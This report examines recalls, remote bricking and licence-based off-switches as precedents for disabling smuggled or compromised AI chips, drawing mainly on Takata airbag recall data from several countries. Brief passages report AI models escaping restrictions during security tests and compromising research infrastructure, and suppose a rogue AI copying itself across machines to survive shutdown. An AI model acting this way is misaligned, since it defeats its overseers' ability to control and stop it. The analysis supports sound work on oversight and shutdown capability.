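# Forced recalls and remote bricking as precedents for disabling compromised hardware

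## What it takes to disable a population of devices

Forced recalls and remote bricking are ways to take devices out of use after they have spread among many users. Governments and companies have tried them on cars, phones, satellite terminals and telecoms equipment. The results are relevant to how many AI devices would stop working, and how soon, if a large number had to be disabled.

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models, and operators usually install them by the thousand in data centres. These chips have almost no recall history. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that no widely deployed technical measure could stop an unauthorised user from running an AI chip after export. The evidence on mass disabling therefore comes mostly from other products.

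### Why someone might disable many AI chips

Compromised hardware can be dangerously insecure, in the wrong hands, or under hostile control.

A software update may not remove a security flaw that lies in the hardware itself. Rowhammer, for example, exploits the way memory chips store data as small electric charges. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory can disturb neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Many data-centre processors use error-correcting codes, which are extra stored bits that let the hardware detect and repair such errors. *GPUThor* (2026) presents the first Rowhammer attack to defeat that protection on graphics processors, which include most AI chips. The attack can give an ordinary program the powers of an administrator. Cloud customers who share one processor are the most exposed, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended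 against Rowhammer*. The researchers flipped no bits in high-bandwidth memory, which is used in the most powerful AI chips, although TNW relays a report that the takeover could still work on Nvidia's A100 server chips. A more serious flaw of this kind might force owners either to replace their chips or to run them at risk.

Theft and smuggling put defect-free chips into the wrong hands. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. The 90% range is wide, from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

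Chips under hostile control may stay in their rightful owner's racks while someone or something else directs them. The controller may be a human intruder or an AI system acting against its operators. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's own models escaped their restrictions during security tests and compromised part of its research infrastructure. A company can switch off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many machines and has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) contrasts this difficulty with the industry's plans for emergency brakes.

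### The methods

The available methods differ mainly in who has to act. In a recall, the maker tells owners about a defect and offers a remedy, usually free, and the owners have to bring the product in or send it back. The Takata airbag recall in the United States worked this way. Some governments also penalise owners who ignore the notice. In an ordered removal, a government tells network operators or public bodies to take out certain equipment, often by a fixed date.

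Other methods need no cooperation from the holder. Remote bricking makes a device unusable through a command or software update sent over a network, as Samsung and mobile carriers did with the fire-prone Galaxy Note 7 phone. A network shutdown permanently closes a service that devices depend on, such as 3G, and cuts off every device that cannot use a newer one. Operators can also refuse service only to devices on a blocklist, or to every device that is not on an approved list. An expiring licence is a time-limited permission that a device needs to keep working, and several designs for off-switches in AI chips rely on one.

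### The four-link chain

Each method depends on a chain of four links. Someone has to identify the device as one of those affected. The campaign has to reach the device or its holder. Somebody, or some piece of software, then has to take the action, and the action has to work. If each link succeeds for a certain share of the devices that passed the link before it, the overall result is a product:

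share neutralised = share identified × share reached × share acted on × share where the action works

A device counts as neutralised when someone has repaired, removed or disabled it so that it can no longer do the harm in question. Suppose a campaign has four steps, and each succeeds for 95% of the devices left from the step before. Out of 100,000 devices, the campaign identifies 95,000 and reaches 90,250. Action follows on about 85,700 and works on about 81,500. The campaign therefore neutralises only about 81% of the population and leaves some 18,500 devices running. To neutralise 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time. The share neutralised also cannot exceed the lowest success rate of any step, so a campaign that can identify only 60% of its targets cannot neutralise more than 60%.

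Identification is the hard part with smuggled chips. CNAS found that, as of December 2024, exporters and US officials had no reliable way of knowing who held an AI chip after export. In one case the think tank describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Small lots are even harder to detect. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips bundled inside contracts worth millions of dollars. Knowing a chip's model and even its serial number is little help if nobody knows which building it is in. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats tracking as a precondition, since authorities must know where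 the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down.

One proposed aid is location verification, which checks where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. If a chip never replies, its location remains unknown, though the lack of a reply may be a reason to investigate.

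Reaching the current owner is a familiar problem in car recalls. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), observes in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) that older cars have often changed owners and return less often to franchised dealers, who know best how to contact the original buyers. Remote methods also require reaching the device itself. Petrie argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown locations.

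The third link often fails because parts are unavailable. NHTSA found that recalls reached a completion rate of roughly 80% when carmakers had a remedy ready within 60 days of reporting a defect, but only roughly 50% when the remedy took a year or more. Delay may not explain the whole difference, since the recalled cars also differed in age and make. Across the major carmakers, 61% of the light vehicles recalled from 2010 to 2022 had received a remedy by the fifth quarter of reporting. Four links that each succeeded just over 88% of the time would produce the same figure, so a low total does not necessarily mean that any one step went badly wrong.

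The last link matters most when the holder resists. Unlike a car owner with a repaired airbag, a smuggler has a strong reason to undo a software lock. CNAS warns that commercial chip-security features do not generally have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

With approved lists and expiring licences, devices stop working by default, so the operator has to identify and reach only those that should keep working. Failing to identify or reach a legitimate device disables it, whereas the same failure in a recall leaves a dangerous device in use. Tampering remains a problem in both cases.

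### Measuring speed and completeness

The completion rate is the share of affected devices that the responsible body reports as dealt with. The remainder is the number of affected devices still working after the campaign. Both can rise at once, as the repair of software flaws shows. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) tracks more than a billion repair records, gathered by the security company Qualys, for flaws in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. Over four years, the number of recorded instances still open 28 days after a flaw entered the catalogue grew from 31 million to 184 million, giving attackers about six times as many openings. The completion rate improved over the same period because the total number of instances grew faster, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, so the share still open at 28 days fell from about 45%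 to 35%.

Speed also needs more than one number. One measure is the time a campaign takes to neutralise 50%, 90% and 99% of the devices. Another is the half-life, the time in which the number of devices still working falls by half. Security researchers have long applied half-lives to software flaws. Qualys' *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* put the average at about 30 days, based on scans made in 2008. If the half-life *h* stayed constant, the share of devices still working after a time *t* would be (1/2)^(t/h). With a 30-day half-life, a campaign would neutralise 50% of the devices in 30 days, 90% in about 100 and 99% in about 199.

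Real campaigns seldom follow that curve. They reach the easy devices first, and the half-life lengthens as more of the remaining devices are lost, neglected or deliberately hidden. In Abbasi's 2025 data, 35% of instances were still open at day 28, a half-life of 18 to 19 days. At a constant pace, the open share would have dropped below 1% in about four months. Instead it levelled off at around 9%, or some 47 million instances with no near-term prospect of repair, so a campaign like that may reach 50% quickly but never reach 99%.

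The measured speed of patching also depends on what is counted. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for organisations to patch a flaw fully, while Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure. The figures most likely differ because they count different units, since an organisation with a thousand affected machines may fix most of them within days and the last few much later.

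### Neutralised and accounted for

A device is accounted for once its case is closed in the records, whether it was neutralised, scrapped or never found. Recall statistics often mix these outcomes. NHTSA takes the number of vehicles recalled and subtracts those that makers report as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. It then divides the number of vehicles remedied, including those that needed no repair on inspection, by the result. The agency cannot independently verify the repairs or the deductions.

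Take an invented recall of 100,000 devices. Owners have 60,000 repaired, the maker lists 20,000 as scrapped, and nothing happens to the other 20,000. Three defensible rates follow from the same facts:

| What goes into the rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired devices, out of all devices | 60,000 / 100,000 | 60% |
| Repaired devices, out of those not listed as scrapped | 60,000 / 80,000 | 75% |
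| Repaired or scrapped devices, out of all devices | 80,000 / 100,000 | 80% |

If the scrapping really took place, 80% most fairly describes the danger removed. If dealers instead resold 5,000 of the "scrapped" devices and these still work, the remainder is 25,000 rather than 20,000, but none of the three published rates changes.

The deductions are reasonable for judging how well a carmaker has served the owners it can still reach. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification and Reporting* (2025) likewise has carmakers in the Takata recall contact owners at least monthly until the car is repaired or accounted for as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable. The same method would be useless against chip smuggling, because the stolen and illegally exported chips are the targets, and subtracting them would reduce the denominator to zero.

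A gap in the records does not prove that the missing devices are in hostile use. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possible smuggling but allows that none of them may have reached China.

The average completion rate across recalls depends on whether it is weighted by the number of vehicles. In NHTSA's example, one recall of about 700 vehicles reached 100% and another of about 3,000 reached 86%. The average weighted by vehicles is 89%, while the simple average is 93%. In its *2025 annual recall completion rates*, NHTSA advises against comparing rates between recalls or manufacturers because parts shortages affect some and not others. Comparisons between cars, phones and AI chips call for even more caution.

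### When the remainder is dangerous

Whether 81% is a good result depends on what the remaining devices can do. One defective airbag can kill a driver, and one insecure processor in a shared server can expose that server's customers, even if all the others have been fixed. When each device can cause harm alone, neutralising each additional one reduces the total danger by about the same amount.

Other harms require many devices in one place. Training one of the most capable AI models takes a large cluster of linked chips, so a few dozen in a university laboratory would not be enough. Petrie's off-switch is therefore meant mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If 466,000 chips have been smuggled, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a campaign with four steps that each succeed 95% of the time would leave about 86,000 working. That is enough for eight such clusters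 if somebody collected them. To leave fewer than 10,000, the campaign would have to neutralise nearly 98% of the chips, which requires a success rate of about 99.5% at each step. A much lower rate might be enough if the remaining chips stayed scattered among hundreds of buyers. Breaking up clusters could then matter as much as finding the last chips, though CNAS points out that the number needed for a given capability falls as chips and algorithms improve.

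An AI system acting against its operators could belong to either group. It may need a whole data centre to run, or it may be able to copy itself from any surviving machine, so that missing a single one could undo the campaign. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown technically fairly straightforward while such a system is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread widely across personal computers.

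## The Takata airbag recall in the United States

The Takata recall is the largest vehicle recall in American history. It covers about 67 million airbags, which the Japanese supplier Takata made and 19 manufacturers installed in tens of millions of vehicles. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States from exploding airbags and lists at least 400 alleged injuries. Carmakers have offered free repairs for more than a decade, with far more publicity and official supervision than usual, yet millions of cars still have the original part. American owners are mostly free to ignore a recall, so the campaign is a good test of how well persuasion works.

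### The defect

An inflator is the metal canister that fills an airbag with gas in a crash. Takata's inflators produced the gas by burning a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. Long exposure to heat, humidity and temperature swings breaks down the propellant, which can then burn too fast. In the worst cases, the pressure bursts the canister and throws metal fragments at the people in the car.

Buretta (2018) warned in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* that the danger grows as the airbags age. John Buretta, a former federal prosecutor, supervised the recalls from 2015 to 2020 as Independent Monitor under NHTSA's settlement with Takata.

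Most of the recalled airbags would still work properly in a crash, so NHTSA tells owners not to have them switched off while waiting for a repair. The only full remedy is to replace the airbag, which requires a part, a technician and the car itself.

### From the defect report to the dealer

A US recall begins when a manufacturer files a defect report with NHTSA. Carmakers then run the recall under the agency's oversight. In the Takata case, there were too few replacement inflators for everyone, so NHTSA set a timetable by risk, with three climate zones and twelve priority groups. In May 2016, for example, carmakers had to recall affected cars of model year 2011 or older in hot, humid states such as Florida, but only those of model year 2004 or older in the coolest states. Manufacturers continued to file defect reports until December 2019.

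Carmakers could identify the affected cars more easily than they could find the owners. A maker can use a car's vehicle identification number (VIN) to work out whether it left the factory with a suspect inflator, but not who owns it today. Most carmakers buy ownership information from data companies, which collect registration records from state departments of motor vehicles (DMVs).

The carmaker must next send owners a first-class letter within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, whether or not a repair is available, according to the agency's report to Congress, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Some owners therefore learn of a danger before it can be fixed. Honda and Toyota began new Takata recalls in November 2026. Honda's interim letters go out from 18 December, while replacements will continue through at least early 2027, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall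 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*.

Replacement parts came slowly because an inflator designed for one model does not fit another. Carmakers had a separate supply deadline for each priority group, from March 2016 for the first to September 2020 for the twelfth. Meanwhile, some carmakers installed newly made Takata inflators of the same type. A new inflator is less likely to explode than an old one, but it ages too, so owners who received one had to come back for a final repair.

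A franchised dealer does the work free of charge, and the carmaker counts it in a quarterly report to NHTSA. The report lists how many vehicles were recalled and how many were "remedied". It also lists "unreachable" vehicles, for which the carmaker could not deliver a notice, and "removed" ones, which were scrapped, stolen or exported.

### Twelve years of progress

A Bloomberg News calculation published in November 2014 found that nine carmakers had repaired about 6% of almost 8 million recalled vehicles (Insurance Journal, 2014). Progress then became harder to track because the recall kept growing. NHTSA (2016) counted 11.4 million repaired airbags as of October 2016, but a year later Insurance Journal (2017) reported that 64% of the affected vehicles still needed repairs. Axios (2020) reported a total of 36 million repaired airbags in January 2020. That December, *Update on the State of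 the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) put the number repaired or otherwise accounted for at about 50 million. The later figures come from CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, as reported by Carrier Management (2025) and Dealership Guy.

| Date | Unit | Recalled by then | Repaired | Still unrepaired | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Vehicles | Almost 8 million | About 6% | About 94% | Insurance Journal |
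| October 2015 | Inflators | 23.4 million | 22.5% | 77.5% | NHTSA |
| October 2016 | Inflators | – | 11.4 million | – | NHTSA |
| September 2017 | Vehicles | 31.5 million | 36% | 20 million | Insurance Journal |
| September 2017 | Inflators | 43 million | About 18 million | 25 million | Insurance Journal |
| October 2018 | Inflators | About 50 million | – | 16.7 million | Buretta; NHTSA |
| January 2020 | Inflators | 56 million | 36 million | 15.9 million | Axios |
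| December 2020 | Inflators | 67 million | About 50 million, including those otherwise accounted for | About 17 million | Buretta |
| April 2025 | Vehicles | – | – | 5.7 million | Carrier Management |
| 2026 | Vehicles | – | – | 4.8 million | Dealership Guy |

The recall kept growing, which obscured much of the repair work. Carmakers repaired 7.5 million inflators in 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020). But the number still unrepaired fell by less than a million between October 2018 and January 2020, because another round of recalls in January 2019 added millions more. The December 2020 figure also includes about 6 million General Motors vehicles whose recall had not yet started.

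Vehicle and inflator counts are easy to confuse because many cars have two defective airbags. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) gives a US total of 67 million vehicles, but NHTSA's 67 million figure is for airbags. In January 2020, there were about 1.35 recalled airbags per recalled vehicle. At that ratio, 67 million airbags would be in roughly 50 million vehicles, and CARFAX's 4.8 million would be about a tenth of them.

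The pace has slowed a great deal. CARFAX counted about 6 million unrepaired vehicles in 2024, and the number fell by 1.2 million, or 20%, over the next two years. At that rate, it would halve in a little over six years and take about two decades to fall below 500,000, roughly 1% of the vehicles recalled. Some of the decline came from scrapping rather than repairs. CARFAX notes that about 4.5% of all vehicles are scrapped each year, which would account for more than 500,000 of the 1.2 million. The number scrapped is probably higher, because the oldest Takata cars are nearly twice the average age.

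Automakers are still adding recalls. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.12 million US vehicles after early signs that the propellant in their airbag inflators was degrading. These inflators contain a drying agent, unlike the millions recalled earlier. All 28 deaths involved inflators without one, according to Claims Journal, and none of the newly recalled inflators has ruptured.

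### Repaired, scrapped or merely closed

Of the 56 million airbags under recall in January 2020, 36 million were counted as repaired and 15.9 million as unrepaired, which leaves about 4 million in neither group. Most of these were probably in cars that carmakers had reported as scrapped, stolen or exported. Scrapping a car usually ends the danger, but an exported car takes its inflator to another country, and a stolen one may still be on the road.

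NHTSA added more reporting categories in 2022. With the agency's approval, a carmaker can now report that an owner refused the repair or never responded. Two other categories cover cars with aftermarket modifications and cars in too poor a condition to repair. NHTSA's chart lists these cases separately from the airbags that remain to be replaced. A car whose owner never responded may therefore be accounted for and still be on the road with its original inflator.

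Up to 30% of the vehicles in some Takata recalls were counted as unreachable, according to NHTSA, though some of these still existed. States have different rules for recording scrapped cars, and the agency cites one organisation's finding that carmakers may mislabel as many as half of some vehicles still in use. Repairs can also be counted twice. Until February 2019, the figures for the first priority groups included some Ford cars twice, once for a temporary inflator and again for the permanent one.

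Other errors make progress look worse than it is. Dealers' repairs take time to appear in the carmaker's records and then in NHTSA's, so the agency considers its completion rates generally conservative.

### Why the remaining cars are hard to fix

Contact details for the owners of old cars soon go out of date. Buretta found that between 20% and 30% of the ownership records for older unrepaired vehicles changed within a year. Registration records are accurate enough to get about 50% or 60% of recalled cars repaired, but by then they are wrong for around half of the cars still unrepaired. The Monitor's teams went door to door in Houston and South Florida and found that nearly half of the records did not identify the current owner. In 80% of those cases the car had been sold, and in the other 20% the owner had moved.

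Bad addresses limit what a letter campaign can achieve. Suppose that 60 of every 100 cars have been repaired and that the records are wrong for half of the other 40. Letters can then reach only 20 more owners, so the completion rate cannot exceed 80% even if they all book repairs. In Buretta's trials, other sources such as utility bills and repair-shop records identified the right owner up to 45% of the time when the registration had been wrong. Those sources would find at most nine of the 20 missing owners and raise the limit to 89%.

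Used-car sales add to the problem. Federal law bars dealers from selling a new car with an open recall, but for used cars the ban applies only to rental companies. A defective car can therefore be sold legally to a buyer whose name the manufacturer does not have.

Many owners who do get the letter misunderstand it. In focus groups and interviews that NHTSA describes, some thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe. Others took the notice for a scam or a sales pitch. People who had received several notices often could not remember any.

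The repair is free, but it takes time. In a 2018 survey by the Monitor, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. Only half were willing to travel up to ten miles, and 38% would wait no more than two hours. A household with one car may have no other way to get to work, and a tradesman can lose a day's earnings. Before 2020, a shortage of parts made things worse, because owners who had been turned away had to be persuaded to try again.

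### How ordinary recalls compare

The Takata campaign did well for a recall of old cars. By December 2020 the completion rate across the first ten priority groups was 79%. Buretta estimated that recalls of similar cars usually level off at around 60%, and many do not get that far. Better tracing of scrapped vehicles may explain part of the difference, so some of the extra 19 points may not be repairs.

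NHTSA reports an average completion rate of 65.8%, weighted by the number of vehicles, for all vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The 61% given earlier covers only light vehicles from the major carmakers, over a slightly different period. Vehicle age is the most important factor in the agency's analysis, and cars up to three years old have a completion rate of around 87%.

Quarterly filings show how soon a recall slows down. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V357* (2026) covers 171,412 Mazdas with airbags that may not deploy in a crash. NHTSA (2026) also published figures for a Toyota recall of 1,716 vehicles with a similar fault.

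| Quarterly report | Mazdas remedied | Share | Toyotas remedied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98,285 | 57% | 660 | 38% |
| Second | 128,068 | 75% | 1,104 | 64% |
| Third | 138,548 | 81% | 1,245 | 73% |
| Fourth | 143,852 | 84% | 1,305 | 76% |
| Fifth | – | – | 1,359 | 79% |
| Sixth | – | – | 1,389 | 81% |

Mazda dealt with about 30,000 more cars in the second report, 10,500 in the third and 5,300 in the fourth. The numbers fell partly because fewer cars were left, but Mazda also dealt with a smaller share of the remaining cars each quarter, first 41%, then 24%, then 16%. Toyota had only about a hundredth as many vehicles and slowed down in much the same way. It could not deliver notices for 135 of them, almost 8%, so it would have reached only 92% even if every other owner had responded.

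Cars are relatively easy to recall because they are valuable and the state keeps a register of their owners. NHTSA notes that completion rates are traditionally lower for child seats, tyres and other equipment, whose owners are harder to reach. Rates are likely to be lower still for cheap household goods, since a shop seldom records who bought a toaster and the owner may find it easier to throw a faulty one away. This removes the danger, but the manufacturer may never hear about it.

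### What brought more owners in

At the start of the Takata campaign, most carmakers sent an occasional letter in English. By 2020 most contacted owners at least monthly, by post, email, telephone and social media, and usually in Spanish as well. Most also offered conveniences such as a loan car or towing. Buretta attributed the improvement to the combination of these measures.

Finding the right owner seems to have made a large difference. Buretta reported in 2018 that, among the oldest cars in the hottest places, carmakers that combined several sources of owner data and frequently updated them had completion rates 23 percentage points higher than the rest. Those companies may also have been more diligent in other ways. The number of manufacturers buying refreshed data rose from three to sixteen in a year.

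Owners were also more likely to get the repair when someone other than the carmaker contacted them. NHTSA found that letters from state DMVs produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' notices alone. By November 2020 such letters had gone to more than 6.5 million owners in 18 states. In Virginia, 37,000 emails to people with electronic toll accounts led to completion rates eight to ten times higher than other methods did. One carmaker got a completion rate 350% higher by sending a joint message with an insurer. These gains are relative, so the completion rate may still be low even after a tenfold increase if it was very low to begin with.

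Under a later federal grant programme, motor-vehicle departments in Maryland, California, Texas and Ohio notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls of all kinds. Owners had nearly 2 million of these repaired, about one in five, while the state programmes ran. That count includes repairs they would have arranged without the reminder.

Sending staff to owners' homes dealt with both bad addresses and inconvenience. Two manufacturers had tried door-to-door canvassing by late 2017, and fourteen had done so a year later. Buretta called the trials a major success. Canvassers could ask a neighbour or new resident where the car had gone, correct the record and book a repair on the spot. NHTSA agrees that the method works but says it is costly, so it suits the most dangerous cars better than tens of millions of cars. Eleven manufacturers also sent technicians to repair cars at home.

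Some of the best results came from businesses that handled many cars. When one carmaker worked with an auction site, technicians repaired about 90% of the vehicles with open recalls traded there. The site already had the cars, so nobody had to find the owners or persuade them to bring their cars in.

Much of this evidence comes from trials that the Monitor and the carmakers ran while several other measures were in progress. NHTSA acknowledges that there is little peer-reviewed research on which messages cause owners to act. The results consistently point in the same direction, but the exact multiples are less certain.

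### "Do not drive" warnings

For the most dangerous cars, manufacturers told owners to stop driving. The clearest success was with the 2006 Ford Ranger pickup, whose repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October, according to NHTSA. The number of unrepaired Rangers halved about every four months over that period, compared with about a year for unrepaired vehicles in the three highest-risk priority groups as a whole.

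This group was small, however. NHTSA's *Low Completion Rates on 'Do Not Drive' Warning* gives a total of 33,320 Rangers, so about 6,000 were still unrepaired at 82% completion. The page dates from partway through the campaign, when 49.2% of the trucks had been "mitigated", a less specific term than "repaired". The warning alone cannot explain the whole increase, because Ford also had its dealers tow the trucks in for free, and NHTSA appealed to the public a second time and named the cities where many of the trucks were.

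The repair rate was higher still for Hondas from model years 2001 to 2003 with especially dangerous inflators, reaching 96% by late 2018. Hondas had also been under recall for longer than most other affected cars.

Manufacturers have since extended the warnings to other cars. BMW did so in 2023 for about 90,000 vehicles, and Fiat Chrysler (FCA) followed in February 2026 for every Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram with an open Takata recall. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* puts that group at about 225,000 vehicles. FCA had already replaced more than 6.6 million inflators by then, so most of its recall was complete, and the remaining cars were those whose owners had not brought them in despite years of letters.

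A stop-drive warning is more useful when the owner can obey it without losing the use of a car. FCA US's *Stop-Drive for All Unrepaired Takata Airbag Equipped Vehicles* (2026) instructs dealers to tow the car or repair it at the customer's home, and to offer a rental if needed. It also prohibits dealer staff from driving the car.

Many owners still ignore the advice. Before FCA's announcement, CARFAX estimated that more than 630,000 US vehicles were under "do not drive" orders for Takata airbags or other defects, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. California Office of Traffic Safety's *State, National and Auto Industry Leaders Urge Drivers to Check* (2026) counted 115,000 registered vehicles with such warnings in California. Some of these may be parked, but a car under a warning can stay registered and on the road.

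NHTSA has no power to make owners repair their cars. It can order manufacturers to send more notices, and states could refuse to register unrepaired vehicles, as authorities in Australia and Japan did. On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata victims, wrote to officials in 56 states and territories asking for such a rule. He wanted it to cover registration renewals, safety inspections and changes of ownership. Manufacturers tend to lose track of cars when ownership changes. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) identified no state that had agreed. Similar proposals in New Jersey in 2003 and in Congress in 2015 never became law. NHTSA cautions that a registration ban would most hurt people with older cars, who are more often poor and less likely to have another way to travel.

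## Penalties for owners who ignored the Takata recall in Australia, Japan and France

Australia, Japan and France have put more pressure on owners than the United States has, by tying the Takata repair to the registration or inspection certificate that every car needs. Australia and Japan report that more than 99% of their recalled cars have been dealt with, but about one in ten of the Australian cars counted as dealt with never got a new airbag.

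### How a repair becomes a legal requirement

Owners may drive a car on public roads only while it is registered and, in many countries, has a current inspection certificate. They have to renew both, so a government can refuse renewal until the carmaker has replaced the airbag. This gives owners a reason to act even if every recall letter went to an old address. An authority can also suspend a registration before it expires or ban the car from the road.

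According to the New South Wales Government's *Takata airbag recall*, the state's transport agency sends owners a letter giving them 28 days to arrange the repair. If they don't, the agency suspends the car's registration, and they may not drive, sell or transfer the car until they prove it has been repaired. The state also refuses to register unrepaired cars that come from elsewhere in Australia or whose registration has lapsed.

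These penalties do not disable the car, so an owner willing to drive illegally can keep using it. The authority also needs an accurate list of unrepaired cars, which only the carmakers can supply.

### Australia's compulsory recall

Recalls in Australia were voluntary at first. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2018) reports that nine suppliers had recalled about 2.7 million vehicles since 2009 and replaced the inflators in about 63% of them. The rate was 84% at the best supplier and 36% at the worst. Another 1.3 million affected vehicles were not under recall. In 2017 one exploding airbag killed a man in Sydney and another badly injured a woman in Darwin, both in cars already under voluntary recall.

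In February 2018 the Australian Government made the recall compulsory. Its *Consumer Goods (Motor Vehicles With Affected Takata Airbag Inflators …) Recall Notice* (2018) put the duty on suppliers, meaning whoever first sold a vehicle in Australia, usually the carmaker or an importer. They had to replace every affected inflator by 31 December 2020, unless the national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), agreed to a later date.

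The order also addressed many of the inconveniences that keep owners from getting repairs. Suppliers had to pay for the repair and any transport, and provide a loan car or other transport on request if the work took more than 24 hours. Owners could use any dealer in the supplier's network. For the most dangerous "alpha" inflators, which had manufacturing faults as well as the usual ageing, suppliers had to offer to tow the car or send a technician. Owners who lived more than 250 kilometres from a repairer, or on an island without one, could ask for special arrangements. After 2019, suppliers could no longer install another affected inflator as a temporary replacement.

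The national order did not penalise owners, but states and territories did. South Australia began refusing registration to cars with alpha inflators in November 2018. Charlwood (2019), in *NSW bans cars fitted with faulty Takata airbags*, reported that New South Wales had also introduced a registration ban by February 2019, leaving Victoria as the only state without one. According to the South Australian Government's *Registration of all remaining cars with defective Takata Airbags under compulsory recall* (2021), the state extended its refusals in August 2020 to cars with any inflator classed as critical, and in June 2021, five months after the national deadline, to all remaining cars under recall.

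The ACCC published monthly repair counts. The shares below are of the final total of 3.06 million vehicles and exclude cars that had received only a stopgap inflator.

| End of | Vehicles repaired | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 348,396 | 11% |
| February 2018 | 1,047,691 | 34% |
| June 2019 | 2,283,657 | 75% |
| December 2019 | 2,593,886 | 85% |
| June 2020 | 2,683,979 | 88% |
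| December 2020 | 2,737,485 | 89% |

The Australian Treasury's *Takata recall reaches conclusion* puts the recall at 99.9% complete on 31 December 2020, but about ten percentage points of that are vehicles that the ACCC excused from repair.

At the end of 2019, the ACCC listed 256,670 vehicles as still needing a new airbag and 206,840 as unrepairable. Over the next 14 months, the number repaired rose by about 152,000 and the number excused from repair rose by about 105,000, so roughly four in ten of the cases closed in that time were closed without a repair.

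### What the 99.9% contains

Under the 2018 order, a supplier could meet its obligation without replacing an inflator. It had to satisfy the ACCC that the car was scrapped, exported, stolen or unregistered for at least two years, or that the owner had ignored repeated notices or could not be found. The ACCC calls such vehicles "deemed compliant". Its breakdown accounts for almost every vehicle in the recall:

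| Status in early 2021 | Vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 2,746,043 | 89.7% |
| Written off or stolen | 118,020 | 3.9% |
| Unregistered for more than two years | 94,927 | 3.1% |
| Owner did not respond | 58,198 | 1.9% |
| Owner could not be contacted | 40,741 | 1.3% |
| Still open | 1,834 | 0.1% |

About 312,000 vehicles were deemed compliant, and adding them to the repaired ones gives the 99.9%. On repairs alone, the rate is about 90%.

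Excluding written-off, stolen and unregistered vehicles raises the rate to about 96.5%, with some 100,000 cars unrepaired. But unregistered cars may be driven again, and including them lowers the rate to about 93%. Including stolen cars could lower it slightly further, but the ACCC does not separate them from write-offs.

The vehicles most likely to still be in use are the 98,939 whose owners did not respond or could not be contacted. The ACCC expected that many of these were already off the road and that state registration sanctions would cover the rest. It also still required suppliers to replace the inflator in any affected car later brought to a dealer.

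The ACCC's breakdown by state includes a category called "Other", for vehicles that carmakers were still trying to locate. Suppliers had replaced only 40% of the airbags in this category, and the ACCC had deemed 60% compliant. The 102,691 airbags deemed compliant in this category were more than a quarter of the national total deemed compliant.

The figures for individual brands don't separate repaired vehicles from those only deemed rectified. The ACCC's table lists 100% of BMW and Toyota vehicles as "rectified", and almost every other brand is above 99%. The "rectified" column totals about 3.06 million vehicles, about 310,000 more than suppliers had repaired, so it must include the deemed vehicles.

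### Japan's refusal of inspection certificates

Cars in Japan have to pass an inspection, usually every two years, to stay on the road. Since 1 May 2018 the transport ministry, MLIT, has refused to renew the certificate of any unrepaired car with one of the Takata inflators most likely to explode. Before that, it used inspections only to hand out warnings.

Under the procedure described in MLIT's *At Vehicle Inspection, Rejection of Vehicles with Faulty Airbags Recalled* (2017), a government database rejects an application to renew a car's certificate if the car is listed as unrepaired. The owner then has to take the car to a dealer and come back with the carmaker's proof of repair. Carmakers had to set up search tools so that garages could check cars beforehand, and to stock enough parts.

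The rule applied to 97 models from nine carmakers, about 1.3 million unrepaired cars as of October 2017. When MLIT announced the plan that August, its *タカタ製エアバッグの更なるリコール改修促進策について* (2017) put the number at about 1.7 million. The later figures come from *タカタ製エアバッグ改修状況*, MLIT's running count of Takata repairs.

| End of | Completion rate, all Takata recalls | Unrepaired cars in the first group facing refusal |
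|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 78.1% | About 1.7 million |
| October 2017 | 83.2% | About 1.3 million |
| April 2018 | 87.9% | 742,657 |
| April 2019 | 95.0% | 231,903 |
| April 2020 | 97.5% | 57,180 |
| December 2020 | 98.5% | 47,742 |
| December 2023 | 99.6% | 34,132 |

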